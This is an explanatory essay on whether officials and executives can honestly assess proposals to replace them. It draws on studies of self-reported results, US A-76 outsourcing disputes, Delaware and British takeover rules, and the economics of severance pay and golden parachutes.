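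The three studies also disagree about age and price. Bargeron and colleagues found that premiums were about 6 percentage points lower when the chief executive was at least 60. Jenter and Lewellen found no significant difference between chief executives aged 64 to 66 and younger ones. In Hartzell and colleagues' sample, older chief executives did better for their shareholders, by about half a point for each year closer to 65. The studies differ in their periods, age groups and kinds of deal, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Bargeron and colleagues think premiums were lower because buyers see less value in companies with older leaders. There is stronger evidence that a chief executive's stake affects whether a company is sold than that it affects the price.

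### Central banks and bond-buying

Most comparisons of insiders with outsiders concern self-assessment in general. In the next three, nobody was proposing to replace the central banks, World Bank staff or education companies, though schools can stop buying a programme that does not work. People may slant their reports more when their jobs are at risk, but readers are also likely to be more suspicious then, so these results are only a rough guide to how incumbents facing replacement would behave.

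Quantitative easing, or QE, is when a central bank buys large amounts of government bonds and other assets to lower interest rates and stimulate the economy. *Fifty Shades of QE*, by Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, compared estimates of its effects by central bank economists with those by university economists. The central bank economists reported larger effects on output and inflation, and their estimated effects on output were more often statistically significant and large enough to matter. They also used more positive language in the summaries of their papers.

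Central bankers may know more about QE than academics do, because they have worked closely with the people who carried it out and may have better data. If so, the academics could be the ones who are wrong. The academics also have an interest in what they find, because a paper that challenges an official view may attract more attention than one that confirms it.

Fabo and colleagues therefore also looked for differences among the central bankers. Those who reported larger effects on output had more successful careers afterwards. A survey of the banks also found that managers were substantially involved in producing research. These findings suggest how bias could arise, but abler economists might also produce larger estimates and win more promotions without being rewarded for convenient answers. At least two of the four researchers worked for central banks, which makes the paper's conclusion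 somewhat more credible because their employers probably did not welcome it.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, objected to the comparison's use of ordinary least squares, which fits a line by minimizing the sum of squared errors and so gives extreme results a lot of weight. Suppose ten academic papers all find an effect of 1, and so do nine out of ten central bank papers, but the tenth central bank paper finds an effect of 6. The central bank average is then 1.5, which is 50% higher than the academic average, even though the typical paper in each group found an effect of 1.

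The original team stood by its findings in a reply, summarised in SUERF's *Fifty shades of QE* (2023). Their graph shows that central bank papers include more very large estimates of the effect on output. If a few of these estimates are technical mistakes, a method that gives them less weight is better. But if central bankers are more willing to believe and publish very large estimates, removing them would remove part of the bias the comparison was meant to measure.

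### World Bank project ratings

World Bank project ratings allow a closer comparison, because staff and evaluators judge the same projects by the same criteria. When a project ends, staff write a report on it and rate the results. The Independent Evaluation Group, a separate unit within the Bank, then reviews every report and gives its own rating. It completed 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year.

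If the evaluators' ratings are consistently lower than the staff's, the staff have probably been generous, but the gap may understate how generous. The evaluators work from their desks, using the staff's report and an interview with the last person to lead the project team. If the report omits a failure and the team leader does not mention it, both ratings may be too high and there will be no gap. The evaluators also have some reason to find fault, because their unit exists to check other people's ratings and would look unnecessary if it always agreed with them.

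Staff also know in advance that evaluators will check their work, so they may lower a rating they expect to be rejected or choose evidence that will support a high one. Either response would narrow the gap, but only the first would make the ratings more accurate. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found that staff treated the reports as a matter of compliance and were less candid.

The same difficulty arises when ratings change over time. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, the share of projects that the evaluators rated satisfactory or better rose from 34% in the 2019 financial year to 51% in 2020, when they rated 3% unsatisfactory and 1% highly unsatisfactory. The projects may have improved a great deal in a year, or staff may have become better at writing reports that support high ratings. To tell which, someone would have to visit a random sample of projects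 and recheck the results.

### Education programmes

Companies and researchers who develop teaching programmes often fund or conduct studies of their own products. Schools use these studies to decide what to buy, so poor results can reduce a developer's sales. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared such studies with independent ones, using the What Works Clearinghouse, an American collection of education research. According to the education magazine Kappan, they examined more than 150 studies and found that those conducted or funded by developers showed larger benefits.

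Wolf and colleagues' abstract, reprinted in Best Evidence's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), reports evidence that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective than the others. They could have been, because developers with good programmes might be more willing to pay for a study, and that would produce the same pattern without any bias. This evidence makes the comparison more persuasive than the one between central bankers and academics, where nobody can be sure which group is closer to the truth.

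According to Kappan, Rebecca Wolf suggested that developers may choose not to publish unfavourable results. Suppose a programme has no effect, but by chance half the studies find a gain of 0.2 on some scale and half find a loss of 0.2. If the developer publishes only the studies that found a gain, the published average is a gain of 0.2. Each published study reports its own results accurately, so an outsider who checked its data would find nothing wrong.

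Wolf and colleagues also thought that researchers might leave out students who were unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests. A later review, described by EdCentral, covered 373 studies with 1,553 estimates of programmes' effects, and recorded whether the person who wrote each test had a stake in the programme. The estimated effects were larger on average when the test writer had a stake, even after allowing for study quality and programme characteristics.

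Some difference in results is to be expected even without bias, because a developer's test may concentrate on what the programme teaches, while a general reading test covers many skills the programme was not designed to improve. The reviewers therefore separated independent tests of particular skills from independent tests of a whole subject. Comparing a developer's test with an independent test of the same skill is fairer, because both are narrow and only one comes from someone with a stake in the result.

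The taxi minister could make the same comparison. If the agency reports that it issues 95% of licences within the legal time limit, she can ask someone with no stake to measure its speed in another way, such as the average number of days applicants wait. A fast agency should do well on both measures. If it does well only on the measure it reported, she should find out who chose that measure and whether they had already seen the results.

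## May an official or director legally judge a proposal for their own replacement?

An official or director may often legally judge a proposal for their own replacement, though it depends on which law applies. Some rules exclude the incumbent from the decision. Others let the incumbent decide and have a court review the decision afterwards, and a few simply permit it. Most of these rules consider what the official stood to lose and pay little attention to what she wrote, because it is usually impossible to prove that an official slanted a report.

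### The maxim and the rule of necessity

Lawyers often quote the maxim *nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one should be a judge in their own cause". A famous English example is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610. The College of Physicians had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without its licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the College's officers were judging a case in which the College would keep half the fine.

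The maxim cannot be followed when everyone who could decide has a stake. Each year from 1976 to 1979, the US Congress passed a law that withheld or reduced a pay rise for federal judges. Some judges sued, because the Constitution forbids Congress to cut judges' pay. Every federal judge who might hear the case, including Supreme Court justices, stood to gain from it. A federal statute also required judges to step aside from cases in which they had a financial interest.

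In United States v. Will (1980), the Supreme Court heard the case despite the justices' own stake in it. It relied on the *rule of necessity*, under which a judge with a stake may hear a case if nobody else can. The Court traced the rule back to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford judged a case to which he was a party because there was no way to appoint anyone else. It held that Congress had not meant the disqualification statute to leave people without a judge. The justices then struck down two of the four laws blocking judges' pay rises, because those two had come too late to stop rises already in effect. They upheld the other two, ruling partly against their own interest.

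The taxi minister can't rely on this rule, because she can always find someone outside the agency to assess the proposal, even if that person knows less about taxis. Officials tend to claim necessity more loosely, to mean that nobody else is well enough qualified.

### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule's 2012 article *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* argues that constitutions often depart from the maxim that no one should judge their own case, and often with good reason. Members of Congress set their own pay, each house judges disputes over its own members' elections, and judges commonly rule on requests that they step aside. Vermeule treats impartiality as one good among several. Getting more of it may require giving up expertise, independence between branches of government, or some of the energy that officials bring to work they control. For example, if an outside body decided who had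 won seats in Congress, it would have considerable power over Congress.

This argument is strong for legislatures and courts but weaker for an agency facing replacement. An agency works for the minister, so she doesn't need to protect its independence from her, though a regulator that Congress or Parliament has deliberately made independent is a harder case. She does need the agency's expertise, but she can get it by having the officials explain, as witnesses, what licensing involves while someone else judges the proposal. Even Congress can't freely set its own pay, since a change can't take effect until after the next House election.

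Vermeule's defenders could answer that a witness with no control over the result will make less effort, or that an outsider will misunderstand what the witness says. The harm from either problem probably varies with the work being judged. The best-known American dispute was roughly about who should maintain the buildings on an air base, and judging that doesn't seem to require rare knowledge.

### How an A-76 competition works

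In an A-76 competition, civil servants and private firms compete for work that civil servants already do. The name comes from a circular that the government's budget office first issued in 1966. The competition forces an agency to assess proposals for replacing part of itself, and firms that lose can complain to GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. GAO's *The Jones/Hill Joint Venture* (2001) describes the procedure that applied at the time:

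1. Officials write a *performance work statement*, which sets out what the work must achieve.
2. An in-house team plans how civil servants could do that work most efficiently, usually with fewer people than before.
3. An independent reviewer checks that the in-house plan can meet the work statement with the staff and materials it proposes.
4. Private firms submit proposals, and a panel of officials evaluates them and helps choose the best one.
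5. If the winning firm offers a better service than the in-house plan, officials improve the plan to match.
6. Officials compare the costs. The firm has to beat the in-house plan by a minimum margin, and they also add the cost of switching to its price.

The adjustments in the last step can decide the result. At a naval air station in California, a firm called Jones/Hill offered to do the work for $127.7 million. Adding the margin and other costs raised this to $149.3 million, so the in-house plan, at $137.6 million, won.

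The disputes were about whether people whose jobs were at stake could write the work statement or evaluate the private firms. Nobody objected to the in-house team competing to keep its members' jobs.

### Wright-Patterson

The Air Force held a competition for operations and maintenance work at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. According to Government Executive's *Feds can't evaluate their competition in A-76 studies*, two contractors submitted proposals and a team of 16 officials evaluated them. Fourteen of the 16, including four of the six core evaluators, held jobs that a contractor might take over. The team found both proposals unacceptable and concluded that the work had to stay in-house. Such a finding gives evaluators a lot of power, because it eliminates a firm from the competition regardless of its price.

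The contractors protested to the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. The Air Force's contracting officer admitted having known of a potential conflict, but said that nobody else was both available and qualified. The Comptroller General found it "implausible" that the whole Air Force had no one else who could evaluate proposals for maintaining a base. In January 1999 he upheld the protests in a decision known as DZS/Baker, after one of the firms.

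The Air Force had good reason to know better, because three years earlier it had given the managers of such competitions a background paper advising them to bring in evaluators from outside the function, from headquarters or other bases.

Antonio's *Conflicts of Interest and Participation on A-76 Evaluation Panels* quotes the Comptroller General, who thought it "self-evident" that people whose jobs were at risk might be unable to give impartial advice, and observed that they were in effect evaluating a competitor's proposal. He did not find that they had judged either proposal wrongly. GAO later explained that because the conflict affected 14 of 16 evaluators, it could not objectively tell from the record whether the firms had been harmed.

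### The Office of Government Ethics disagrees

Eight months later, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, told agencies that employees in this position were not breaking the conflict-of-interest statute. OGE's *DO-99-035* (1999) reaffirmed an exemption for people who take part in A-76 competitions.

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own financial interests. It covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions. If the taxi agency were a US federal agency, the statute would cover its officials' letter to the minister unless an exemption applied. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) accepted that the statute also covers evaluating a bid for one's own work.

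But the law allows the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) to exempt interests that are too remote or inconsequential to matter, and in 1995 OGE exempted most interests in federal pay and benefits. Employees may make a decision that affects a whole office or group they belong to, but not one that affects their own salary individually.

According to *Ethics Guidance*, a 1999 OGE document, officials had disagreed for years about whether a government salary counted as a financial interest under section 208. After consulting the Department of Justice, OGE decided that it did, and then exempted most cases.

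This exemption is sensible for everyday administration. Without it, it would be hard to find a federal employee who could legally work on federal pay scales, a problem similar to the one the judges faced in Will. But the exemption is much harder to justify for outsourcing. An official who is replaced loses the same salary whether she leaves alone or with 200 colleagues, and if she likes her colleagues, she may fight harder for all of them than for herself.

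GAO stood by its decision. Its general counsel, Robert Murphy, replied in the *Letter to OGE Regarding Conflicts of Interest in A-76 Cost Comparisons* (November 1999) that section 208 set only a minimum standard. The government's procurement rules went further, requiring officials to "avoid strictly" any conflict of interest with contractors, or even the appearance of one.

The same rules included the phrase "except as authorized by statute or regulation", and OGE had argued that its exemption was such a regulation. Murphy found in the drafting papers that the Interior Department had asked for the phrase because some laws give preference to particular groups, such as Indian-owned businesses. The phrase qualified the duty to treat everyone alike, and the duty to avoid conflicts was in a separate sentence. Murphy seems to have had the stronger argument.

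He also cited an Army rule that barred members of the function under study from sitting on the evaluation panel but let them advise it, which addresses the worry about losing expertise.

### The panel and the individual

OGE and GAO disagreed partly because they had different jobs. OGE interprets a law under which an employee can go to prison, so it has to be able to tell each employee whether she may take part. She often has no say in who else is on the panel, so it would be strange if whether she commits a crime by joining depended on how many of the other evaluators were also affected.

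GAO hears complaints from firms that want to know whether they lost a competition fairly. It doesn't punish evaluators, but if something has gone wrong, it can recommend that the agency repeat the evaluation with different evaluators. The number of affected evaluators matters a great deal, because their colleagues might outvote one of them but would be unlikely to outvote fourteen.

Antonio noted that OGE's rules are about officers and employees, and that its memorandum did not say whether they also governed the make-up of a panel. He wondered whether GAO would have accepted a panel with fewer affected members. If the rules cover only individuals, both bodies could be right, because an employee could legally sit on a panel that her agency should never have appointed.

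OGE was not satisfied with that. In its comments to the budget office, *Proposed Revision to OMB Circular No. A-76* (2002), OGE repeated its earlier warning that GAO's approach could produce "competing, contradictory, and multiple ethics systems". It suggested calling the conflicts that GAO had identified "organizational", so that employees wouldn't confuse them with violations of ethics law. This was a reasonable request, since an official who is told she has a conflict of interest will want to know whether she may be breaking the law.

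### Colleagues and spouses

GAO's *IT Facility Services-Joint Venture* (2000) concerned a firm whose proposal for work at Fort Lee, an Army base in Virginia, the Army had rejected for offering too few staff. Four of the seven evaluators worked in the areas under study, but none of their own jobs was at risk. The firm argued that the evaluators might still want to protect their colleagues and subordinates. GAO dismissed this concern as "too speculative and tenuous".

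One of the four had a husband whose job was at risk. The Army replied that he would probably lose it even if the work stayed in-house, but GAO said she should not have served. It still rejected the protest, because this time it could check the score sheets. She and five of her six colleagues had rated the proposal marginal or unacceptable overall. Four of the six had found problems with the firm's staffing, and nothing in the record suggested that she had influenced them.

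Comparing scores is a useful test, but it assumes that the evaluators formed their views separately. If she had persuaded the others, the score sheets would have looked the same.

The line between evaluators and their colleagues is practical because it is easy to establish whose job is at risk. But it leaves out most of the institutional stake. A manager who keeps her post still loses much of what made it worth having when a contractor takes over most of her department.

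The most consequential error at Fort Lee was in the in-house plan, which proposed 134 full-time staff. The Army's appeal board found this too low and added about 49, which means the plan had understated the staff needed by more than a quarter. The work then went to another contractor, Johnson Controls. Removing every interested evaluator from the panel would not have corrected the staffing figure.

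The budget office tightened its guidance in August 2000, too late for this case. It told agencies to exclude from the evaluation team anyone who held a position in the function under study, unless the head of the contracting activity authorised an exception.

### Setting the test and then taking it

At the naval air station in Lemoore, California, which turned down Jones/Hill, the conflict arose before any firm had submitted a proposal. A Navy employee wrote most of the work statement and then led the team that wrote the in-house plan. A consultant from the private firm E.L. Hamm edited both documents.

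The Navy had meant to keep the two teams separate but broke its own rule for these two people. The employee told the station's commanding officer that the arrangement might not look good. The commander let him go ahead after the employee gave an assurance that he had written "an unbiased document". Another qualified person had been due to lead the in-house team.

GAO drew on the conflict rules for private contractors, which cover three situations:

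- A firm learns something from one government contract that gives it an unfair advantage in competing for another.
- A firm helps to set the terms of a competition that it then enters.
- A firm has to evaluate itself or a related organisation.

Wright-Patterson was a case of self-evaluation. At Lemoore, GAO found that the in-house team had better information and a chance to set the terms. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the taxi agency also gained most from setting the terms.

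The Navy replied that its work statement listed only the outcomes it wanted, so the statement could hardly favour one way of achieving them, and that bidders would quickly notice any bias. It added that Hamm had no reason to cheat because the firm's fee did not depend on who won. GAO pointed out that a consultant that helps an in-house team win can expect other in-house teams to hire it.

Lemoore's in-house plan also cut the staff of the ground electronics division from 34 people to the equivalent of about six, and the staff of the firefighting school from seven to one. The Navy's independent reviewer had relied on a contractor to check these numbers. Nearly two years later, the contractor's representative could not explain how he had decided that the staffing was sufficient, and had no documents to support his decision. GAO concluded that the Navy had no reasonable basis for saying the plan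 provided enough staff, but did not conclude that it provided too few. By then, a repeat of the cost comparison and further admitted errors had reduced the in-house plan's cost advantage from $11.7 million to about $6 million.

GAO recommended that the Navy start again, with different people writing the work statement and the in-house plan. The usual remedy in an ordinary competition is to exclude a competitor that wrote the terms, but the A-76 rules did not allow this for the in-house plan. GAO also told the Navy to put the existing plan into effect as far as practicable in the meantime, because it would save money, so the incumbent kept the work despite losing the case.

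### The Navy asks GAO to think again

The Navy asked GAO to reconsider, arguing that the in-house team was not a competitor because its plan was not legally an offer. GAO's *Department of the Navy--Reconsideration* (2002) rejected this argument and quoted the team's leader. He had testified that almost all of the team members' jobs were under review, which gave them "a pretty strong incentive" to compete.

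The decision drew a distinction that the taxi minister could use, between roles that require neutrality, such as writing the terms of a competition, and roles that permit advocacy, such as helping one side to win it. The agency's officials could argue for the agency as hard as they liked, provided that other people wrote the terms and judged the proposals. GAO accepted that people writing a work statement have to talk to those who do the work, and objected only when the same person played a leading part on both sides.

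The Navy also complained that Jones/Hill had never identified a sentence in the work statement that favoured the in-house plan. GAO answered that the people who wrote it had made countless choices about what to require and how to measure it, and bidders could see only the final text. GAO reasoned that the rule would be largely meaningless if a firm had to prove which rejected alternative would have won it the contract. It would therefore presume that a conflict had done harm unless the record showed otherwise, as the record had at Fort Lee.

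This is harsh on an honest official, who can lose a case without having been biased. But it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which keeps the records and chooses the people involved. It also gives the agency a reason to keep good records, since they may be its only defence.

GAO confirmed the principle but withdrew most of the remedy. The Navy said the ruling could affect 160 of its current studies, and the Defense Department feared widespread cancellations. GAO applied the rule only to future cases and dropped its recommendation for a new work statement at Lemoore. Jones/Hill received only corrections to the in-house plan and a new cost comparison.

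GAO also allowed for waivers. If an agency had too few people with the necessary knowledge, it could proceed despite a conflict. The contracting officer at Wright-Patterson gave a similar excuse, but a waiver requires a senior official to put the reasons in writing, and GAO can check them against the record.

### The 2003 circular and the moratorium

The budget office rewrote the circular in 2003. Its draft required separate teams to write the work statement, prepare the in-house bid and evaluate proposals. The draft also denied staff who worked on the solicitation or the in-house bid the usual first claim to jobs with a winning contractor. The final version kept the teams separate and barred employees whose jobs were directly affected from the evaluation board, in effect adopting GAO's position.

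These rules have had little use lately. In 2009 Congress barred agencies from spending money on A-76 competitions, and it has renewed similar restrictions since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Agencies* (2026). The competitions had become controversial, partly because an independent review found that A-76 had contributed to problems at Walter Reed, the Army's hospital in Washington. In May 2026 the Defense Department's procurement guidance, *PGI 207.3* (2026), still described the government-wide moratorium on transferring civilian employees' work to contractors as "ongoing".

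The moratorium on public-private competitions removes the conflict of interest because no one decides whether a contractor should replace the incumbents. Incumbents keep their work even if a contractor would do it better, and no one has to compare the two. The Congressional Research Service found no studies of public-private competitions from the previous five years.

The Heritage Foundation's *Renewing OMB Circular A-76 Competitions* argues that bringing back the competitions could save a great deal of money, but concedes that earlier ones suffered because agencies had no methodical way to define their current work and calculate its value. A rule about who sits on the panel would not fix that problem. In April 2025 the deputy defense secretary also wrote that the department should prioritise privatising every function that did not inherently belong to government.

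If Congress lifts the moratorium, GAO's old decisions may need to be re-examined. GAO based its reasoning on the wording of the old procurement rules, and in June 2026 the budget office, OMB, announced the formal publication of a general overhaul of those rules.

### Company directors in Delaware

Company directors facing a hostile bid are in a stronger position than the taxi officials, because they control the company as well as advising its shareholders. They can sell a division the bidder wants, or issue new shares to make the company more expensive to buy.

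Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts normally presume that directors acted honestly and with adequate information. In Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was too generous when a board resists a takeover. It spoke of the "omnipresent specter" that directors may be acting mainly in their own interests. Before they get the benefit of the usual presumption, they have to show two things:

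- They had reasonable grounds, after a proper investigation, for believing that the bid threatened the company.
- Their response was reasonable in relation to that threat.

Unocal's directors passed the court's test when they resisted a takeover by Mesa. Mesa already owned about 13% of the company and had offered $54 a share in cash for enough shares to give it control. The remaining shareholders would later receive debt securities, which the board thought were worth much less. Shareholders who considered $54 too low might therefore have sold anyway, for fear of ending up with the securities. The board responded by offering to buy back shares at $72 from everyone except Mesa. The court accepted that the threat was real and the response reasonable, and gave weight to the board's majority of outside directors.

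The test is stricter than OGE's exemption, since a judge examines the directors' reasons, but much more lenient than a ban. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, keep blocking a $70-a-share cash offer they had resisted for about a year. They were using a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive by letting other shareholders buy new shares cheaply. The judge said he thought the pill had served its purpose but that precedent required him to uphold it.

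In 2015, Airgas agreed to another company's offer of $143 a share. This makes it harder to assume the directors were just protecting their posts, though it doesn't prove they were right to wait, because share prices in general had risen a good deal by then.

### The British alternative

British directors have much less freedom to resist a bid. Under the Takeover Code, which governs bids for British public companies, a target's board needs shareholders' approval at a meeting before it takes any action that might frustrate a bid. This rule applies once a bid has arrived or the board has reason to think one is imminent. A British board would have needed that approval to make Unocal's buy-back offer.

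The Code stops directors from deciding the outcome of a bid but requires them to assess it. The board has to give shareholders its opinion of the bid, and can also publish profit forecasts or look for a rival buyer. The British targets that Kyriazis studied could use these means to defend themselves. If managers are trying to buy the company, directors who would stay on under the new ownership should not normally join in the board's opinion.

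The Code has a separate rule to protect shareholders from offers like Mesa's, a danger Delaware's judges might see in restraining directors. Anyone who acquires 30% of a company's voting rights normally has to offer to buy everyone else's shares too, at no less than the highest price paid in the previous year. This makes it hard for a bidder to frighten shareholders into selling by threatening those who are left behind. Britain can safely restrain directors partly because it protects shareholders in this other way, and a country that copied only the restraint might do worse than Delaware.

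British shareholders, like the taxi minister, make the decision but depend on the incumbents for much of their information. To correct for this, the Code requires the board to obtain independent advice on the bid and tell shareholders its substance, although the board chooses the adviser and the company pays.

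## Can assessors be paid or protected so that they report truthfully?

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly control who may assess or decide, without changing the assessor's stake in the outcome. The taxi minister could change that stake instead. If the agency's officials would lose nothing by its closure, they would have no financial reason to mislead her, and she could still use their knowledge. Companies try to do this by giving *severance pay* to incumbents they replace. Severance pay for an executive after a takeover is called a *golden parachute*.

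The difficulty is that a payment large enough to make bad incumbents leave may make good ones leave too.

### Making only the bad incumbent leave

Suppose the agency's director knows whether she is good at running licensing, but the minister doesn't. She earns £100,000 if she stays, however well licensing goes. The minister can't set severance pay so that she leaves only if she is bad at the job, because whether she is good or bad, she will stay if offered £90,000 and leave if offered £110,000.

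Now suppose the director earns £150,000 if licensing meets its targets and nothing if it doesn't. A good director meets them 80% of the time, so she expects £120,000 from staying. A bad one meets them 20% of the time and expects £30,000. Severance pay anywhere between those two figures makes the bad director leave and the good one stay. The minister learns what the director knows from her choice, without having to believe anything she writes. (A cautious director might prefer a certain £90,000 to an 80% chance of £150,000, so the usable range is probably narrower.)

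In *CEO Replacement Under Private Information*, Inderst and Mueller (2010) analyse this problem for a chief executive who privately knows how much the firm will be worth if he stays. The board also has to motivate him to work hard. If leaving paid as well as staying, he could neglect the job, prove a poor choice and collect his severance pay. Staying therefore has to pay more than leaving, so he wants to stay even when a successor would do somewhat better. They conclude that the board may do better to use steep performance pay, which makes staying unattractive to bad chief executives, than simply to reward them for quitting.

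An earlier version, Inderst and Mueller (2006), *CEO Compensation and Private Information*, explains why a fixed wage cannot do this. The chief executive would always prefer the larger of the wage and the severance pay. If the two were equal, he would have no reason to make an effort.

### Why too few incumbents leave

A bonus makes severance pay cheaper, but the minister still has to pay it. Suppose meeting the targets is worth £1 million to the public, and the contractor would be worth £520,000 after its fee. The director may also be middling:

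| Director | Chance of meeting targets | Worth to the public | Expected pay if she stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | £800,000 | £120,000 |
| Middling | 50% | £500,000 | £75,000 |
| Bad | 20% | £200,000 | £30,000 |

The contractor would do better than both the bad director and the middling one. Severance pay just above £30,000 removes only the bad one. To remove the middling one too, the minister has to offer just above £75,000, and she has to pay the bad one the same because she can't tell them apart. If the three kinds of director are equally common, she should keep the middling one, because she would pay £45,000 more to each bad director to gain £20,000 from replacing each middling one.

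Higher severance pay also weakens the incentive to work hard. Suppose a director who works hard is equally likely to turn out good, middling or bad, while one who neglects the job always turns out bad but saves effort worth £40,000. With severance pay of £30,000, hard work brings her £75,000 on average and neglect brings £70,000, so she works hard. With severance pay of £75,000, hard work brings £90,000 and neglect £115,000, so she neglects the job. The minister could restore the incentive by raising the bonus, but a bigger bonus makes a middling director want to stay, so severance pay has to rise again. The director will work hard and, if middling, be willing to leave only when the bonus reaches £400,000 and severance pay reaches £200,000, far more than a slightly better contractor is worth.

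The working paper *CEO Replacement under Private Information* (Inderst and Müller, 2009) proves that the same thing happens in general. When the incumbent is almost as good as the successor, replacing the incumbent would gain the firm almost nothing but would require the board to raise severance pay for everyone who leaves. The board therefore always keeps some incumbents whom it would replace if it knew what they knew.

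In Inderst and Müller's model, a legal or political limit on severance pay reduces what a failed chief executive can collect, but it also leads more chief executives to hide the fact that they should go. Such limits are understandably popular. Walt Disney's shareholders, for example, sued over severance pay worth $130 million for Michael Ovitz, who had spent 14 months at the company.

A board can also offer too much severance pay at the last moment. Once the chief executive has done the work and learned how good a match he is, a larger payment can no longer discourage that work, so the board has a reason to offer one. If he foresees this "golden handshake", he has less reason to work in the first place. Inderst and Müller find that the firm does better if it can commit itself not to renegotiate. A minister who announces an abolition before discussing terms with the director has made no such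 commitment.

### Bonuses that depend on the incumbent's own figures

The taxi agency compiles its own waiting times. If its director earns £150,000 for meeting a target and nothing for narrowly missing it, she has a strong incentive to alter a few dates.

Inderst and Müller allow for this by assuming that the chief executive can falsify the firm's results at some personal loss. The best scheme then pays nothing up to a threshold and a growing amount beyond it, like a share option. The easier it is to falsify results, the more slowly pay has to rise with them, and the more severance the board has to offer to get the same number of bad incumbents to leave. Accounts that are harder to falsify therefore save money on severance. The taxi minister might do better to pay for an independent count of waiting times before offering the director a payment.

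The theory also covers closing an organisation. *Incentives for CEOs to Exit* (Inderst and Mueller, 2005) treats a firm's shutdown as one kind of change that a chief executive may know is right and still resist. It cites two studies as evidence that steep incentive pay helps. One found that firms whose chief executives held more stock options were more likely to liquidate voluntarily. The other concluded that incentive plans at General Dynamics, an American defence company, were large enough to make executives sell off much of the firm, even if it meant losing their own positions. Both studies concern owners who wanted the highest price for their assets, whereas a public agency has no share price that rises when it closes.

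### When private information causes too many dismissals

Inderst and Müller also consider a board that knows more than the chief executive, and find that it dismisses chief executives too often. Suppose the minister can see that the director has a 55% chance of meeting her targets. The director is worth £550,000 and the contractor £520,000, but the director's expected bonus is £82,500. Paying it would leave the minister with only £467,500, so the minister prefers the contractor. Severance pay above £52,500 would exceed the minister's gain from replacing the director, so the better director would stay.

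Xiaojing Meng of New York University finds that boards can dismiss chief executives too often even when the chief executive is the one with private information. In her model, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement*, the chief executive chooses a project and then carries it out. A chief executive with an easy project is tempted to call it difficult to get a larger bonus. If the board commits to dismissing anyone who reports a difficult project, it doesn't have to offer that person a bonus, and it can then pay less to those with easy projects. The board therefore dismisses people even though no successor is any better. Meng's result depends on incumbents who gain by making their work look harder than it is, which sounds more like an agency seeking a bigger budget than one facing closure.

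Almazan and Suarez (2003) assume that the board and the chief executive know the same things, so that replacement is always efficient, and ask instead how to get the chief executive to invest in the firm. Severance pay strengthens his position when the board wants to negotiate his departure. Inderst and Mueller explain that this can motivate effort more cheaply than a bonus, because what he gets in those negotiations depends on what he has built. Almazan and Suarez argue that shareholders may even benefit from combining a fairly weak board with generous severance pay. But their argument is about effort and gives little guidance on getting an honest report.

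### How long the protection lasts

In 2015 the bookseller Barnes & Noble hired Ronald Boire as chief executive for three years, with a renewal for two more on agreed terms. He would receive severance pay if the company dismissed him before a renewal date, but not if it declined to renew. The company forced him out after a year, and his severance pay came to $10.5 million.

Vladimirov (2021), in *Contract Length and Severance Pay*, argues that a contract's length is the period during which dismissal triggers a payment. A short contract makes replacement cheap, but as it runs out, the manager has more reason to hide bad news or inflate results. The board then has to judge by measured performance. Vladimirov cites Liu and Xuan's finding that managers are less likely to reveal bad news near the end of a contract, and other studies that link severance agreements with more truthful managers. A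 minister would therefore be unwise to request an assessment from a director whose contract expires in three months.

The severance pay needed to get an honest report from a manager also depends on what the manager could earn elsewhere. If dismissal means a large fall in income, severance pay has to be higher, so boards offer it less often. Vladimirov tested this on large American companies by using changes in how strictly states enforced noncompete agreements. These changes affect managers' job prospects but not the companies they run. As he had predicted, severance pay was lower and contracts were longer where prospects were better. This is a bad sign for agencies, because the officials who know most about a subject such as taxi licensing may have skills that no other employer wants.

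### Do golden parachutes work?

Most of the evidence on whether such payments change behaviour comes from takeovers. *For Whom Golden Parachutes Shine*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, gives the argument for the payments, which is that executives without a golden parachute may be too reluctant to sell and can often derail a sale they dislike.

In *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders* (2014), Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang followed large American companies from 1990 to 2007. In an average year, 6.68% of companies with golden parachutes received a takeover bid in the following year, compared with 4.67% of those without. The figures for completed acquisitions were 5.18% and 3.41%.

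Executives who expect a bid might ask for a parachute, so parachutes could be associated with bids without changing anyone's behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, new parachutes should predict bids much better than old ones, because executives can rarely foresee a bid many years ahead. Bebchuk and colleagues found that old and new parachutes had effects of similar size, so at least part of the association probably arises because parachutes make executives more willing to sell.

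Shareholders received a lower premium when a company with a golden parachute was sold, but the greater chance of a sale outweighed this. With a parachute, a 5.18% chance of a roughly 33% premium is worth about 1.7% of the company's value each year, compared with about 1.2% for a 3.41% chance of a roughly 36% premium without one.

The size of the parachute also matters. *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes* (Fich, Tran and Walkling, 2013) studied 851 offers made between 1999 and 2007 and compared each chief executive's parachute with the pay he could expect to lose. When this ratio was one standard deviation higher, the chance of completing the deal was 6.9 percentage points higher and the premium was 2.6 points lower. On the average deal, the lower premium cost shareholders $127 million, while the average parachute paid about $4.9 million.

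Those two effects almost exactly cancel. On average, buyers completed 87.8% of the deals and offered a premium of 35.9%, so a shareholder could expect a gain of 0.878 × 0.359 = 31.5%. With the larger parachute, the expected gain is also 0.947 × 0.333 = 31.5%. Fich and colleagues suggest that cautious shareholders might prefer the larger parachute because it gives the same average gain with less risk. The buyers' shareholders also did better when the parachute was larger, which suggests the chief executives had been easier to bargain with.

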